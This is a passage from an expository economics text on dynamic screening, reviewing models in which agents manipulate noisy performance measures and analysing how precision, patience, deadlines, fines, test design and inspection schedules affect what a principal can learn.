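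The harm in the approval model also depends on the principal's inability to commit to a standard. If she could announce a standard of 11 and keep to it in the numerical example without noise, meeting it would not be worth it for anyone below quality 11. Only good applicants would try, and she would get the full 0.8. With noise, she would set the standard high enough to put off some good applicants as well, so greater precision would draw in only good applicants. Si and Zhou prove that more precision always helps her when she can commit.

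But she would want to break this promise. Once only good applicants are trying, a signal just below the standard probably comes from a good applicant who was unlucky, so she would like to approve him. If bad applicants expect this leniency, they will try too. In a related result, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study data that become less informative the more heavily decisions depend on them, and find that a decision maker should commit to give such data less weight than she would later like to.

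The principal also needs to be believed if she chooses a noisier test instead. In Si and Zhou's model, a principal who can choose the precision in secret will pick the most precise test available, because it is best for her whatever effort applicants make. Applicants expect this and behave accordingly, so she ends up in the pitfall. An investor who says she will look only at rough monthly estimates, but has access to the company's live data, is in the same position. Si and Zhou show that if the principal can commit to only one of the two, committing to the standard is at least as good for her as committing to the precision.

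### What to estimate before changing the noise

A principal who is considering a more precise measure should first estimate λ, r1 and the share of a bad agent's gains that full mimicking would use up. If this share exceeds λ/(r1 + λ), a very precise measure will reveal the agent's type. If it doesn't, precision hurts her beyond some point, and she needs the full calculation to find out whether she has passed it. She can skip that calculation if r1 is above the threshold r\* at both the old and new levels of ψ, because bad agents then won't mimic at either level and the change is safe.

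She also has to consider whether the new measure would be harder to fake. Theorem 3 holds the cost of mimicking fixed, as if the investor received the same subscriber counts with less noise. If she switches from downloads to retention, both ψ and c may rise. Suppose ψ doubles to 3 and full mimicking costs the agent 1.5 instead of 1, while his earnings without mimicking stay at 2, so u falls to 0.5. The value of her position at even odds then rises from 0.081 to about 0.18. If the cost had stayed at 1, the value would have fallen to 0.007. An investor with a limited budget for better data should therefore spend it on figures that are expensive to fake before spending it on reducing noise.

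If she adds noise, she must be unable to remove it. For example, to raise the standard deviation of the monthly figures from 2,000 to 3,300, an outside auditor could add a random number with a standard deviation of about 2,700 to each report and never disclose the original. Reporting an exact total less often would only delay the information, because the total still contains all of it.

After any change, she can use average performance to estimate mimicking, as described in the previous section. At even odds in the example, the average rises from 0.82μ to 0.99μ when ψ goes from 1.5 to 3. If she sees a rise like this after improving her reporting, the reports look better but she is probably learning less from them.

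The principal's estimates will be rough, and in this example she loses more if the measure is too precise than if it is too noisy. At even odds, she loses 93 percent of what she could have had if ψ is about three times its best value, and roughly 60 percent if it is about a third of its best value. But this calculation assumes that good agents keep performing however noisy the measure is, and experiments by de Haan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that.

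## Patience, the ratchet effect and committing to a rule in advance

Patience makes the principal more willing to wait for evidence, but it gives a bad agent more reason to protect his reputation. Ekmekci and colleagues work out which effect is stronger.

If the principal becomes more patient but the agent does not, she comes close to learning his type. His peak intensity doesn't depend on her discount rate r2, so the measure stays as informative as before and she waits longer to learn from it. As r2 approaches zero, her cutoff approaches 1 and her payoff approaches what she would earn if she knew his type.

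As the agent's discount rate r1 approaches zero while the principal's stays fixed, the agent mimics almost fully at and below the cutoff. The cutoff falls to the break-even belief p\*\*, and the principal's payoff falls to the no-information value, so in the limit she learns nothing useful.

Theorem 4 covers the case in which the principal and the agent both become patient at comparable rates, meaning that r2/r1 approaches a positive number. The outcome is the same as when only the agent becomes patient. The principal's payoff approaches the larger of zero and her expected payoff from stopping at once. A bad agent gets u if the initial belief is below p\*\* and nothing if it is above. In the running example, he would earn 2 if he could stay forever without mimicking, but hiding his type reduces this to u = 1.

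The table shows the example solved again for different discount rates. The last column gives the value of the principal's position at even odds, as a share of what she would earn if she learned the type immediately.

| Agent's rate, r1 | Principal's rate, r2 | Peak intensity | Cutoff p\* | Share of full-information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.563 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 68% |
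| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.504 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.992 | 0.508 | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.992 | 0.57 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.500 | under 0.001% |

Modest changes in the agent's patience bring the example close to the limit. If his discount rate halves, the principal has to cut hers by a factor of about twenty to keep roughly the same share.

In the venture example, 0.25 of each discount rate comes from the chance of a product launch, which ends the relationship. The row where both rates are 0.25 therefore describes an investor and a founder who don't discount the future at all. They would reach the limit only if the launch were also very far off.

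### Why the agent's patience counts for more

Suppose both discount rates fall from 0.5 to 0.25. An extra unit of mimicking raises the agent's payoff by ψ²(1 − a) × (−v′) and lowers it by r1c, where −v′ is what he loses when the principal's log-odds rise by one unit. When the rates fall, r1c halves, while −v′ at the cutoff rises from about 1.3 to about 13 because a patient agent has a long future to lose there and the half unit of time he can expect before her next chance to stop matters little to him.

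For the agent to remain indifferent, 1 − a must shrink by a factor of about 20. Learning at the cutoff slows by the square of that factor, or nearly 400 times. The principal's own patience makes her willing to wait only about twice as long.

Changing the unit of time gives another way to see this, because halving both discount rates is equivalent to keeping them fixed while doubling λ and multiplying ψ by √2. More patience therefore works like a clearer measure combined with more frequent decisions, and either can hurt the principal when bad agents manipulate the measure. Theorem 3, on very precise measures, required λ to exceed r1c/u for the principal to end up with nothing useful. That threshold falls to zero as r1 does, which is why Theorem 4 has no condition on λ.

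The proof of Theorem 4 resembles that of Theorem 3, but it uses a version of the Learning Lemma in which the discount rate shrinks instead of the noise. It also adds a step at the start, which shows that a patient agent gets almost nothing once the principal is nearly sure that he is bad. If he still got a substantial payoff, the relationship would have to last a long time even by a patient player's standards, and the principal would do better to drop him at her next chance.

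The proof requires comparable discount rates because Ekmekci and colleagues show that the evidence takes too long to arrive, given the agent's rate, and they need the same to be true given the principal's. If the two rates are equal, a delay that cuts a payoff to 1 percent of its value for him does the same for her. If her rate is a tenth of his, the payoff keeps 63 percent of its value for her, and she may find the evidence worth waiting for. The result also holds if the agent's patience grows faster than the principal's, but it doesn't cover the case in which both become patient and hers grows faster.

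### A ratchet effect

Ekmekci and colleagues call Theorem 4 a strong form of the ratchet effect. The effect usually appears in models of pay. A firm that learns that a worker is very productive will want to demand more work or pay less for it, so the worker hides his ability. In the stopping game, the bad agent hides his type because he too knows that the principal will use what she learns against him.

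The principal would like to promise a bad agent that she will keep him for a while if he reveals himself. He might prefer that to the burden of mimicking a good agent for years, and she would know whom to drop at the end. But once he had revealed himself, she would gain 1 in the example by dropping him at once and less by keeping her promise. He expects her to break it, so he mimics a good agent instead.

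### What a patient agent does reveal

*Reputation and Screening in a Noisy Environment with Irreversible Actions* (Ekmekci and Maestri, 2019) studies patient players in a more general game than the 2022 paper does. In each period, the principal either stops for good or waits. If she waits, the agent chooses from a finite list of actions and she sees a noisy signal of his choice. There can be several kinds of good agent, each committed to its own pattern of behavior. Both players have the same discount factor.

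Their main theorem shows that as the players in this long game become patient, their payoffs approach those of the only equilibrium of a very short game. In the short game, the agent chooses a pattern of behavior once, the principal observes it exactly, and she then decides whether to stop. The noise therefore doesn't affect payoffs in the limit. The theorem covers every Nash equilibrium, including those in which strategies depend on more than the current belief, so for patient players it rules out the other equilibria that Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper left possible. However, the good types still make no choices.

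When there is only one kind of good agent, Theorem 4 follows easily from the short game. Any pattern other than full mimicking would expose the bad agent, so he mimics fully. The principal learns nothing and acts on her initial belief. She continues if that belief is below p\*\*, which gives the bad agent u, and stops if it is above.

With several kinds of good agent, a patient bad agent does reveal something, because he has to choose which kind to imitate. Suppose 40 percent of agents are bad, 30 percent are strong performers and 30 percent are modest performers who are also worth keeping. Let the break-even belief be 0.5 for both good kinds, as in the running example. Imitating a modest performer leaves a bad agent with 1.5 per unit of time, compared with 1 for imitating a strong one.

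The bad agents would all prefer to imitate modest performers, but if they all did, they would outnumber the real ones by 40 to 30, and the principal would drop everyone who looked modest. In equilibrium, 30 percent of the population are bad agents who imitate modest performers, and 10 percent are bad agents who imitate strong ones. An agent who looks modest is then bad with probability 0.5, and one who looks strong is bad with probability 0.25. The principal keeps everyone who looks strong and drops a third of those who look modest. This reduces the expected payoff from imitating modest performers to 1, which makes bad agents indifferent between imitating modest and strong performers.

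Her belief has moved from 0.4 to either 0.5 or 0.25, but she gains nothing from what she has learned. At 0.25 she continues, as she would have done anyway, and at 0.5 stopping and continuing are worth the same to her. The published version, *Wait or act now?* (Ekmekci and Maestri, 2022), states the general conclusion that a patient agent reveals, at the beginning of the relationship, virtually everything that influences the principal, and that the principal doesn't benefit from it. The working paper does allow for agents whom she wants to drop and who never imitate anyone, for example because they perform badly whatever is at stake, and she identifies these quickly.

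A patient agent forms his reputation almost at once and keeps it for a long time, whereas a less patient agent in the 2022 game keeps adjusting his mimicking as the principal's belief changes.

Ekmekci and Maestri also show that when the signal is always noisy, the principal eventually drops every bad agent. As in the stopping game, the bad agent can't mimic the good one perfectly forever, so the principal keeps learning a little about which type she faces. She also eventually drops a good agent with a probability equal to the initial odds that the agent is bad divided by the break-even odds.

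With the running example's payoffs and an initial belief of 0.2, that probability is 0.25. The principal eventually drops all the bad agents and a quarter of the good ones, or 40 percent of all agents. This happens so late that it hardly affects even patient players' payoffs. An outsider who saw only the final count might still conclude that her screening worked well.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

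Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that a principal facing patient agents may need other tools, such as deadlines, grace periods, pay or investment that depends on performance, and huge fines, but they don't analyze any of these formally. If these tools work, each does so by changing one side of the agent's trade-off between the loss from a worse reputation, −v′, and the cost of mimicking, c.

| Remedy | Effect on the agent's trade-off | Support |
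|---|---|---|
| Rarer chances to stop | An exposed agent stays longer, so −v′ falls | Proved for very precise measures (Theorem 3 and Corollary 2) |
| Grace period | Same, for a fixed time | Suggested only |
| Fixed review dates | −v′ is low after a review and high before one | No proof in this game |
| Deadline | −v′ can rise or fall, depending on what happens afterwards | Suggested here; proved useful in a different game |
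| Fine for manipulation | c rises | Effect on r\* proved; enough to restore learning only if very large |
| Performance-based stakes | Can change both −v′ and c | Suggested only |

### Deciding slowly and grace periods

Rare chances to stop act as a commitment, and changing the time units shows how much patient players can gain from this. Suppose r1 and r2 are equal and approach zero, but the principal slows her decisions in proportion, so that λ stays just below r1c/u. Theorem 3 then applies, so she learns the type almost at once by a patient player's standards, and her payoff approaches c/(u + c) × p × w_NI.

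In the example, this is half of what she would earn if she could identify and drop bad agents immediately. At even odds she gets 0.25, compared with zero under Theorem 4. The delay is worthwhile if the initial belief is below 2/3, but above that she does better to stop at once.

The gain doesn't require extreme patience. With both discount rates at 0.125 and ψ still at 1.5, a principal's position at even odds would be worth only 0.007 if she had a chance to stop every two units of time on average, and 0.144 if she had one every eight. The right delay therefore depends on the agent's horizon, and an investor whose founders plan for the long run should make it harder for herself to leave quickly.

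A grace period replaces the random delay with a fixed one. The principal promises not to stop before some date T, whatever the reports look like. A bad agent who makes no effort to hide earns u + c until then, which is worth (u + c)(1 − e^(−r1T)). This is at least as good as mimicking fully forever if

T ≥ ln((u + c)/c)/r1

or about 1.4 units of time in the example. If r1 fell to 0.1, the grace period would have to be about 7 units long. With equal discount rates, a grace period of this length also reduces the value of dropping a bad agent by half.

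The comparison shows how long a grace period has to be, but it doesn't prove that one would work, because a bad agent has options besides hiding forever and never hiding. He might save his effort until T approaches and then mimic heavily, weakening the evidence just before the principal uses it. Fixed review dates create the same opportunity before every review. To avoid this, she has to commit to a random delay, like the one in the model.

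### Deadlines

Chen and Ishida (2015), in *A Tenure-Clock Problem*, compare a principal who commits to a deadline with one who can end a project whenever she likes. The agent is either good or mediocre, and only he knows which. A good agent chooses between low effort and costly high effort, which makes a breakthrough more likely. A mediocre agent can never succeed, so he always chooses low effort. The project ends when the agent makes a breakthrough or the principal gives up.

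A good agent who expects plenty of time puts off hard work. Because he is working less, the absence of a breakthrough is weak evidence about his ability, so the principal is slower to give up. He then expects even more time and works even less. A deadline breaks this cycle. Chen and Ishida derive a necessary and sufficient condition for a deadline to benefit the principal. In general, it does when both sides have a strong enough incentive to delay. They argue that this helps explain "up-or-out" rules in universities, law firms and consulting, where jobs depend heavily on ability and change little over time or between ranks.

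A principal without a deadline can give up too early as well as too late. If a good agent who makes little effort almost never succeeds, the principal learns too slowly for it to be worth waiting until her belief reaches break-even. She then stops while the project still looks worthwhile, which never happens in the stopping game.

Procrastination and manipulation need different remedies. In Chen and Ishida's model, a deadline helps because the good agent works harder as the deadline approaches, so success or failure is more revealing. In the stopping game, any extra effort before a deadline comes from the bad agent and makes the measure less revealing.

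If the principal promises tenure to any agent she hasn't dropped by the deadline, a bad agent who gets through can stop mimicking and still earn u + c forever, which is worth 2 to him in the example. He has more to gain than in the original game, where he must keep protecting his reputation, so he is more eager to mimic as the deadline gets close.

If the relationship ends at the deadline for everyone, a bad agent has less to lose as the deadline approaches, so he mimics the good agents less. But the principal then loses the good agents too, unless she can offer them a new arrangement based on what she has seen. A bad agent would anticipate that offer and again have a reason to mimic.

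In their working paper, Ekmekci and Maestri discuss a case of this kind in which the principal can end the trial by either promoting or demoting the agent. They report that screening isn't effective there either.

### Fines and performance-based stakes

A fine directly raises the cost of mimicking. Suppose it raises c from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the agent's earnings without mimicking at 2, so that u falls to 0.5. In the example, his peak intensity drops from 0.83 to about 0.36. The same fine is less effective against a more patient agent, whose peak intensity would be about 0.72 if r1 were 0.25 and about 0.95 if r1 were 0.1.

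Theorem 4 holds for any fixed c as long as u is positive, so a sufficiently patient agent will accept any fine that leaves him something. The "huge fines" that Ekmekci and colleagues mention must therefore be large enough that the expected fine uses up everything the agent would gain by staying and mimicking. In the example, that is 1 per unit of time on top of his original cost. If the authorities catch a full-time manipulator only once in twenty units of time on average, each fine has to be about 20, which may be more than a founder can pay.

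Performance-based pay is riskier, because it can reward the manipulation that the principal wants to discourage. If an agent who performs like a good one receives an extra 0.4 per unit of time, a bad agent's net loss from full mimicking falls from 1 to 0.6. The threshold r\* rises, and less patient agents start to mimic. Paying more for better figures therefore isn't enough to screen agents. The principal would have to offer terms that a bad agent prefers to the ones a good agent would choose, such as a payment for leaving early. She would have to fund this payment and make sure that good agents didn't take it too.

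Ekmekci and colleagues leave the optimal contract for their game as an open problem. It would have to specify jointly when to stop, what to pay and how to use past reports, and the remedies above are only parts of it.

### Promises to many agents

In *Turning the Ratchet*, three of the same economists, Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), solve a related contracting problem in which the principal can keep her promises without outside enforcement. She deals with a large population of agents at once, as a firm does with its workers or a retailer with its suppliers. Each agent has either low or high costs, and only the agent knows which. In each period, the principal asks each agent for a quantity and offers a payment. She can bind herself for the current period but can break any promise about later ones.

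With a single agent, the ratchet effect returns. If he reveals that his costs are low, the principal will pay him less from then on, and he can do little except leave. With many agents, everyone sees when the principal breaks a promise, and those who haven't yet revealed their costs then never do. She keeps her promises to agents who have already revealed their costs so that the others will reveal theirs.

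This works only if the principal always has more to learn. In an optimal arrangement that induces any low-cost agents to reveal themselves, a different group does so each period, and all do so eventually. If they all revealed themselves at once, the principal would have nothing left to lose by breaking her promises.

A low-cost agent who comes forward goes through two phases. In the first, the principal pays him as if his costs were high and asks for a large quantity, so he works hard and earns a profit. Both the quantity and the payment gradually decline. In the second phase, she pays him only his true cost and keeps the entire gain.

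The principal pays most of the reward early because a promise about the near future is easier to believe than one about the distant future. But she can't pay it all at once, because high-cost agents would then pretend to have low costs, take the money and leave.

The arrangement isn't always possible. When the players are sufficiently patient, every optimal arrangement induces revelation if and only if keeping her promises gains the principal more than it costs her. The gain is the information that further agents will reveal. The cost is the profit she owes to those still in the first phase, plus the waste from asking them for inefficient quantities. If the cost is greater, she does best to offer everyone the same contract and learn nothing. Patience prevents learning in Theorem 4, but with enough agents it can lead to full revelation here, because a patient principal cares about what the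 remaining agents will tell her.

*Turning the Ratchet* doesn't solve the stopping game. Its principal sees exactly what each agent produces, so agents have no noisy measure to manipulate. The agents who hide are the ones she values most, and when she finds them she changes their terms instead of dropping them.

An investor with many startups could still try to use the same kind of enforcement. Suppose she promises every founder another year of funding if he admits early that his business is failing. Founders talk to each other, so if she cuts one off after he confesses, the rest will go back to inflating their reports. She has a reason to keep the promise as long as she expects more confessions, but that reason weakens as her fund approaches its last investments. Founders of viable startups must also have no reason to confess falsely, which is plausible if they expect to lose more than they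 gain when the year is over.

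## Designing the test itself

Promises help a principal only if agents believe them. She may achieve more by changing the evidence she looks for. In the earlier sections, she could change how precise her measure was or how often she made decisions, but she always used the same measure. An employer with a new worker on probation can also choose whether to look for misconduct or outstanding work, and how intensively to look. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé let the principal make both choices at every moment, while a bad agent decides whether to fake the evidence.

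### Passes and fails

At each moment the principal hires the agent permanently, fires him or keeps him on probation. During probation she sets a pass rate and a fail rate. Passes arrive at random at the first rate, but only while the agent makes a high effort, and fails arrive at random at the second, but only while he doesn't. A good agent always makes the effort. A bad agent can make it too, at a cost of c per unit of time, and his results then look exactly like a good agent's. As in the stopping game, the principal gets nothing from the effort itself.

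If bad agents don't imitate good ones, a single result shows which type the agent is, because only a good agent can pass and only a bad one can fail. For a startup, a pass might be a large customer's decision to renew a contract, and a fail might be an audit that finds fake user accounts. In the model, the principal must hire after a pass and fire after a fail.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
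| H | The agent's payoff if she hires him | 1 |
| F | The agent's payoff if she fires him | −1 |
| G | The principal's payoff from hiring a good agent | 1 |
| B | The principal's payoff from hiring a bad agent | −1 |
| c | What imitation costs a bad agent per unit of time | 1.6 |
| k | What probation costs the principal per unit of time | 0.25 |
| r | The discount rate of both players | 1 |

The values come from an illustration in the paper, and the results below come from solving the paper's equations with those values. Firing is worth zero to the principal, so her break-even belief is 0.5. Unlike the founder in the earlier example, the agent earns nothing while on probation, so the payoffs in the two examples are not comparable.

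### How hard she can test

Let v be the payoff a bad agent can expect if no result arrives in the next instant. Over a short time dt, imitation costs him c × dt. It gives him a chance of a pass, equal to the pass rate times dt, which would raise his payoff from v to H. It also spares him a chance of a fail, equal to the fail rate times dt, which would lower his payoff from v to F. He therefore refrains from imitation only if

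pass rate × (H − v) + fail rate × (v − F) ≤ c

If the principal tests harder than this, he imitates the other type, both types produce the same results, and she pays for probation without learning anything. The inequality therefore limits how hard she can usefully test, and in equilibrium she always tests up to that limit.

If v is −0.257, the bad agent gains 1.257 from a pass and loses 0.743 from a fail. With a budget of 1.6, the principal can look only for passes, at a rate of 1.6/1.257 = 1.27, look only for fails, at a rate of 1.6/0.743 = 2.15, or look for both at lower rates. If she sets the two rates equal, v drops out of the inequality, because the agent's gain and loss add up to H − F whatever v is. The highest equal rate is c/(H − F), which is 0.8 in this example.

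In the stopping game, a very precise measure fails because bad agents respond by mimicking good ones almost fully. Here the principal keeps precision below the level at which bad agents would gain from mimicking, so nobody manipulates in equilibrium. The possibility of manipulation still hurts her because it forces her to learn slowly.

### Why she looks for one kind of result at a time

The budget and the principal's payoff from testing are both linear in the two rates, so she puts the whole budget into whichever kind of result gives her the higher return per unit of budget, and combines the two only where the returns are equal.

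The return depends partly on what the bad agent could gain or lose. When his prospects are poor, he loses little from a fail, so the budget allows a high fail rate. When he is close to being hired, a pass adds little to his expected payoff, so the budget allows a high pass rate. The principal therefore looks for fails when she is more suspicious and for passes when she is less suspicious.

| Belief p | What the principal does | Pass rate | Fail rate |
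|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | Hires at once | | |
| 0.42 to 0.66 | Looks only for passes | 1.33 falling to 1.11 | 0 |
| 0.66 | Looks for both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.66 to 0.69 | Looks only for fails | 0 | 2.88 rising to 3.20 |
| Above 0.69 | Fires at once | | |

A principal who starts at even odds at first looks for passes at a rate of 1.27, and her suspicion grows as long as none arrives. As the time when she will start looking for fails gets closer, a bad agent's prospects worsen and he has more to gain from a pass, so she has to lower the pass rate to keep him from imitating. After about 0.55 units of time, 48 percent of good agents have passed, and p, her belief that a remaining agent is bad, reaches 0.66. She then looks for passes and fails at the same rate. Since both types are now equally likely to produce no result, her belief stays constant while she waits, on average another 1.25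 units of time, for a pass or a fail.

If she starts at p = 0.68, she looks for fails, and her suspicion shrinks while none arrives. The bad agent's prospects improve, so he has more to lose, and she has to lower the fail rate as p falls towards 0.66. So in both ranges, she tests less intensely the longer she goes without a result.

Once probation has begun, the principal never hires or fires an agent just because no result has arrived. If she planned to look for passes until some date and then fire him, a bad agent would have almost nothing to lose from a fail shortly before that date. She could then look for fails very intensively without provoking imitation, which would be better than firing him without evidence. Similarly, if she planned to look for fails and then hire him, a bad agent would eventually have almost nothing to gain from a pass, so she could look for passes intensively instead.

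Every agent who enters probation therefore gets the right decision in the end, but good and bad agents wait different lengths of time. If the principal starts from even odds, a good agent waits 1.05 units of time on average and a bad one 1.80, because a bad agent can't produce a result until the principal starts looking for fails. If she starts from a probability of 0.68 instead, a good agent waits 1.28 on average and a bad one 1.16.

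### When probation is worth its cost

Probation is worthwhile at some beliefs only if the benefit of equal testing exceeds its cost at the break-even belief, where hiring and firing are both worth zero. In the example, equal testing at that belief finds a good agent at a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each good agent is worth 1 to the principal, so the benefit is 0.4 per unit of time and the cost is 0.25. In general, c must exceed k(H − F)(G − B)/(−GB), which is 4k with the example's payoffs.

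Two more thresholds determine which results she looks for. The first is a probation cost of k = rBF/(H − F), which is 0.5 here, and the second is an imitation cost of c = k(H − F)/G − rF, which is 1 + 2k here. The table covers every case for the example's payoffs.

| Cost of probation | Cost of imitation | What the principal does at intermediate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Any k | c up to 4k | Hires or fires at once |
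| k below 0.5 | c between 4k and 1 + 2k | Looks for passes |
| k below 0.5 | c above 1 + 2k | Looks for passes at lower p and fails at higher p |
| k of 0.5 or more | c above 4k | Looks for fails |

The second and fourth rows also have a single belief at which she looks for passes and fails at equal rates. Looking for passes requires cheap probation because she has to keep paying while she waits for good news. Looking for fails requires costly imitation because otherwise she could not set a fail rate high enough to be worth the wait. With k at 0.25, she would stop looking for fails first if c fell below 1.5 and give up probation altogether at c = 1. She would then hire everyone she thought more likely good than bad.

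Cetemen and Dilmé prove that this equilibrium is unique among those in which strategies depend only on the current belief and bad agents don't imitate. Their proof compares the principal's test at each belief with other tests she could run at that moment, not with every possible plan.

The rule that she must hire after a pass and fire after a fail also matters. If she could ignore the result, neither full imitation nor no imitation could be an equilibrium at a pass rate above the budget, for much the same reason as with a patient agent in the stopping game. Cetemen and Dilmé report that their equilibria still hold with this discretion for some parameter values, but for others the players have to randomize. An employer could commit herself with a contract that guarantees a permanent job after a successful assessment.

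### What manipulation and lack of commitment cost her

To isolate the effect of manipulation, Cetemen and Dilmé solve a version in which bad agents can't imitate and the two rates can add up to at most 4. This is a case of the problem of dividing attention between sources, which Yeon-Koo Che and Konrad Mierendorff solved in 2019. The limit of 4 is higher than any total the principal uses in the original equilibrium, so it doesn't slow her there. In another version, bad agents can imitate, but the principal can commit at the start to a complete plan for testing and stopping. The table compares the results from even odds, again calculated from the paper's formulas. The commitment results are for a limit of 4 on each rate.

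| | Value to the principal | Average wait, good agent | Average wait, bad agent | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation possible | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.68 | Fires 1 good agent in 15 |
| Manipulation possible | 0.105 | 1.05 | 1.80 | None |
| Manipulation possible, with commitment | 0.135 | 0.63 | Forever | Never fires bad agents |

Without manipulation, the principal looks for passes at the full rate of 4 and fires anyone who hasn't passed after 0.68 units of time. This is quick, but she fires a few good agents who happen not to pass in time. The threat of manipulation makes her decisions more accurate from this starting point, but only because it makes firing after a search with no passes unattractive, and she is much worse off overall. At more extreme beliefs, manipulation makes her less accurate. An unmanipulated test would be worth running at any p between 0.21 and 0.94,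 but with manipulation she decides at once unless p is between 0.42 and 0.69.

If the principal can commit to a plan and starts from even odds that the agent is good, her best plan is to look for passes forever at a constant rate of 1.6 and never fire anyone. A bad agent who can count on staying has an expected payoff of zero instead of −0.257. He therefore gains less from a pass, so the principal can look for passes more intensively. The drawback is that she keeps every bad agent on probation, even when she is almost certain that he is bad.

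If the principal starts at a p between about 0.66 and 0.73, her best plan is to look for fails at the highest available rate, 4, and for passes at a rate of only 0.44. The low pass rate keeps a bad agent's prospects so poor that he loses just 0.2 from a fail. The principal must then refuse to hire an agent without a pass, even when the absence of a fail has almost convinced her that he is good. A manager with the power to confirm or dismiss staff would find either plan hard to stick to.

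Commitment doesn't always lead to a constant test. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) studies a principal who commits to a monitoring plan to motivate an agent's effort over time. When she wants persistent effort, the best plan uses bad news that leads to immediate termination, and this news becomes more precise and less frequent as time passes. By contrast, the principal in *Dynamic Test Design* wants to identify a fixed type and values effort only as evidence.

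### Good agents who choose, testing errors and patience

In the stopping game, a good agent who can choose his performance may give up along with the bad ones. Cetemen and Dilmé show that their equilibria remain equilibria when good agents choose their effort, as long as effort costs them less than it costs bad agents. Suppose it costs a good agent 0.8 per unit of time, half of what it costs a bad one. At even odds, a good agent gains only 0.87 from a pass, because he has better prospects anyway. But the test that makes bad agents just willing not to imitate good ones has a pass rate of 1.27, so effort earns a good agent 1.11 per unit of time, which is more than it costs him.

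The principal can't improve the test by deliberately letting some bad agents pass or some good agents fail. An agent's incentive to imitate depends on how much effort changes his chances of passing and failing. Passes and fails that occur regardless of effort don't change that effect. They only replace some of her testing with random hiring and firing. This result applies to errors she could avoid, not to errors that are part of the only test available.

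Patience harms the principal less here than in the stopping game, where the principal gets no useful information if the players are patient. Cetemen and Dilmé find that the condition under which probation is worthwhile doesn't depend on either player's discount rate. If that condition holds and both players become very patient, the principal looks only for fails. A patient bad agent gives more weight to his eventual dismissal, so his prospects on probation are already poor and an early fail makes them only slightly worse.

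The difference arises because this principal can keep the test below the level at which imitation becomes worthwhile. The result also assumes that H and F are fixed. If they were the present values of future earnings, they would grow as the agent became more patient, and the principal would have to test more slowly.

### Approving some bad agents on purpose

According to *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), deliberate errors do help in a one-off test. The paper's leading example is vehicle emissions testing, which car manufacturers have manipulated with software that reduces emissions only under test conditions. The principal's gain from approving an agent is his quality s, so she wants to approve him if s is at least zero. Every agent values approval at 1 and can secretly falsify his quality, at a cost that rises with the size of the falsification.

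The principal announces a standard above zero and a top chance of approval for any agent who meets it. If an agent reports a lower quality, his chance is the top chance minus what it would cost him to falsify up to the standard, or zero if that cost exceeds the top chance. He then gains nothing by falsifying. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that a test of this form is optimal if one large falsification never costs more than reaching the same level in two steps, and if falsifying from zero up to the highest quality costs more than falsifying from zero down to the lowest.

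Good agents below the standard are indifferent between reporting honestly and falsifying up to it, but the principal wants them to falsify. If they do, all good agents get the highest chance of approval, while bad agents report honestly and get a low chance. The principal can make good agents strictly prefer falsification by lowering the approval chances for reports between zero and the standard.

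In their illustration, quality is spread evenly between −3 and 2, and a falsification of size d costs γ × d/(1 + d). Approving everyone would lose her 0.5 on average, so without a test she would reject everyone and get zero. The table, calculated from their formulas, also shows what she would get from an ordinary test that approves any reported quality of at least zero.

| Cost scale γ | Standard | Approval chance of good agents | Approval chance just below zero | Her payoff | Payoff from the ordinary test |
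|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 0.31 | 0 |

When γ is 2, raising the standard to 1 keeps out every bad agent, and the principal earns 0.40, as much as if she could observe quality directly. When γ is 1.3, some bad agents would manipulate to meet even the highest possible standard, so she gives them a small chance of approval if they don't. For an agent with quality −0.5, reaching the standard would cost 0.93. She approves him 7 percent of the time if he is honest, which makes him indifferent between honesty and manipulating to guarantee approval. When γ is 1, she also has to reject a fifth of good agents, because approving all of them would require her to approve too many very bad ones.

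This accuracy comes at the expense of good agents. When γ is 1.3, an agent with quality zero spends 0.87 to get an approval worth 1. In the emissions example, a regulator who adopted such a test would be relying on manufacturers of compliant cars to cheat, which may be hard to defend in public.

Random approval helps here because the chance of approval varies with the reported quality, which changes what an agent gains from falsifying. By contrast, the errors that Cetemen and Dilmé rule out don't depend on what the agent does. Their principal can also weaken the temptation to falsify by testing more slowly. A principal running a one-off test can't trade time for accuracy, so she gives up some accuracy instead.

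Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the principal needs to commit only to the test, because also committing to an approval rule wouldn't improve her payoff. She does better if she can detect how much an agent has falsified, because she can then reduce the weight she gives to a good result in proportion. Detection matters most when falsification costs the agent little. If it costs nothing, she can learn nothing useful without detection.

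### Surprise inspections and scheduled reviews

A principal who inspects must also decide whether to announce the date in advance. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator and a firm whose quality switches between high and low over time. The firm's effort makes high quality more likely, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. An inspection costs the regulator money and publicly reveals the firm's current quality. The regulator commits to an inspection policy that keeps the firm working at full effort.

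Extra effort today pays off only if it raises quality and the quality is still high when the next inspection reveals it. If θ is the rate at which quality changes and T the time until the next inspection, the firm keeps working if, at every moment,

average of e^(−(r + θ)T) ≥ cost of effort × (r + θ)/θ

With a discount rate of 0.1 per year, a θ of 0.4 and an effort cost of 0.4, the right side is 0.5. If inspection dates are fixed, the regulator has to inspect at least once every 1.39 years. With surprise inspections that are equally likely at any moment, one every two years on average is enough, so she needs about 30 percent fewer.

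Fixed review dates cost more than surprise inspections because the firm is most tempted to slacken just after a review, when the next one is furthest away. A schedule strict enough to deter slackening then is stricter than necessary for the rest of the period. Surprise inspections keep the incentive not to slacken just strong enough throughout.

The drawback of surprise inspections is that one may come soon after another, when the regulator still has a good idea of the firm's quality and learns little. She should use fixed dates if she mainly wants information and surprise inspections if she mainly wants effort. If she wants both, the best policy may begin with a period without inspections, after which she inspects some firms at once and the rest at random times. In the example, if this period lasts half a year, she should inspect 28 percent of firms when it ends and the others at a rate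 of 0.5 per year.

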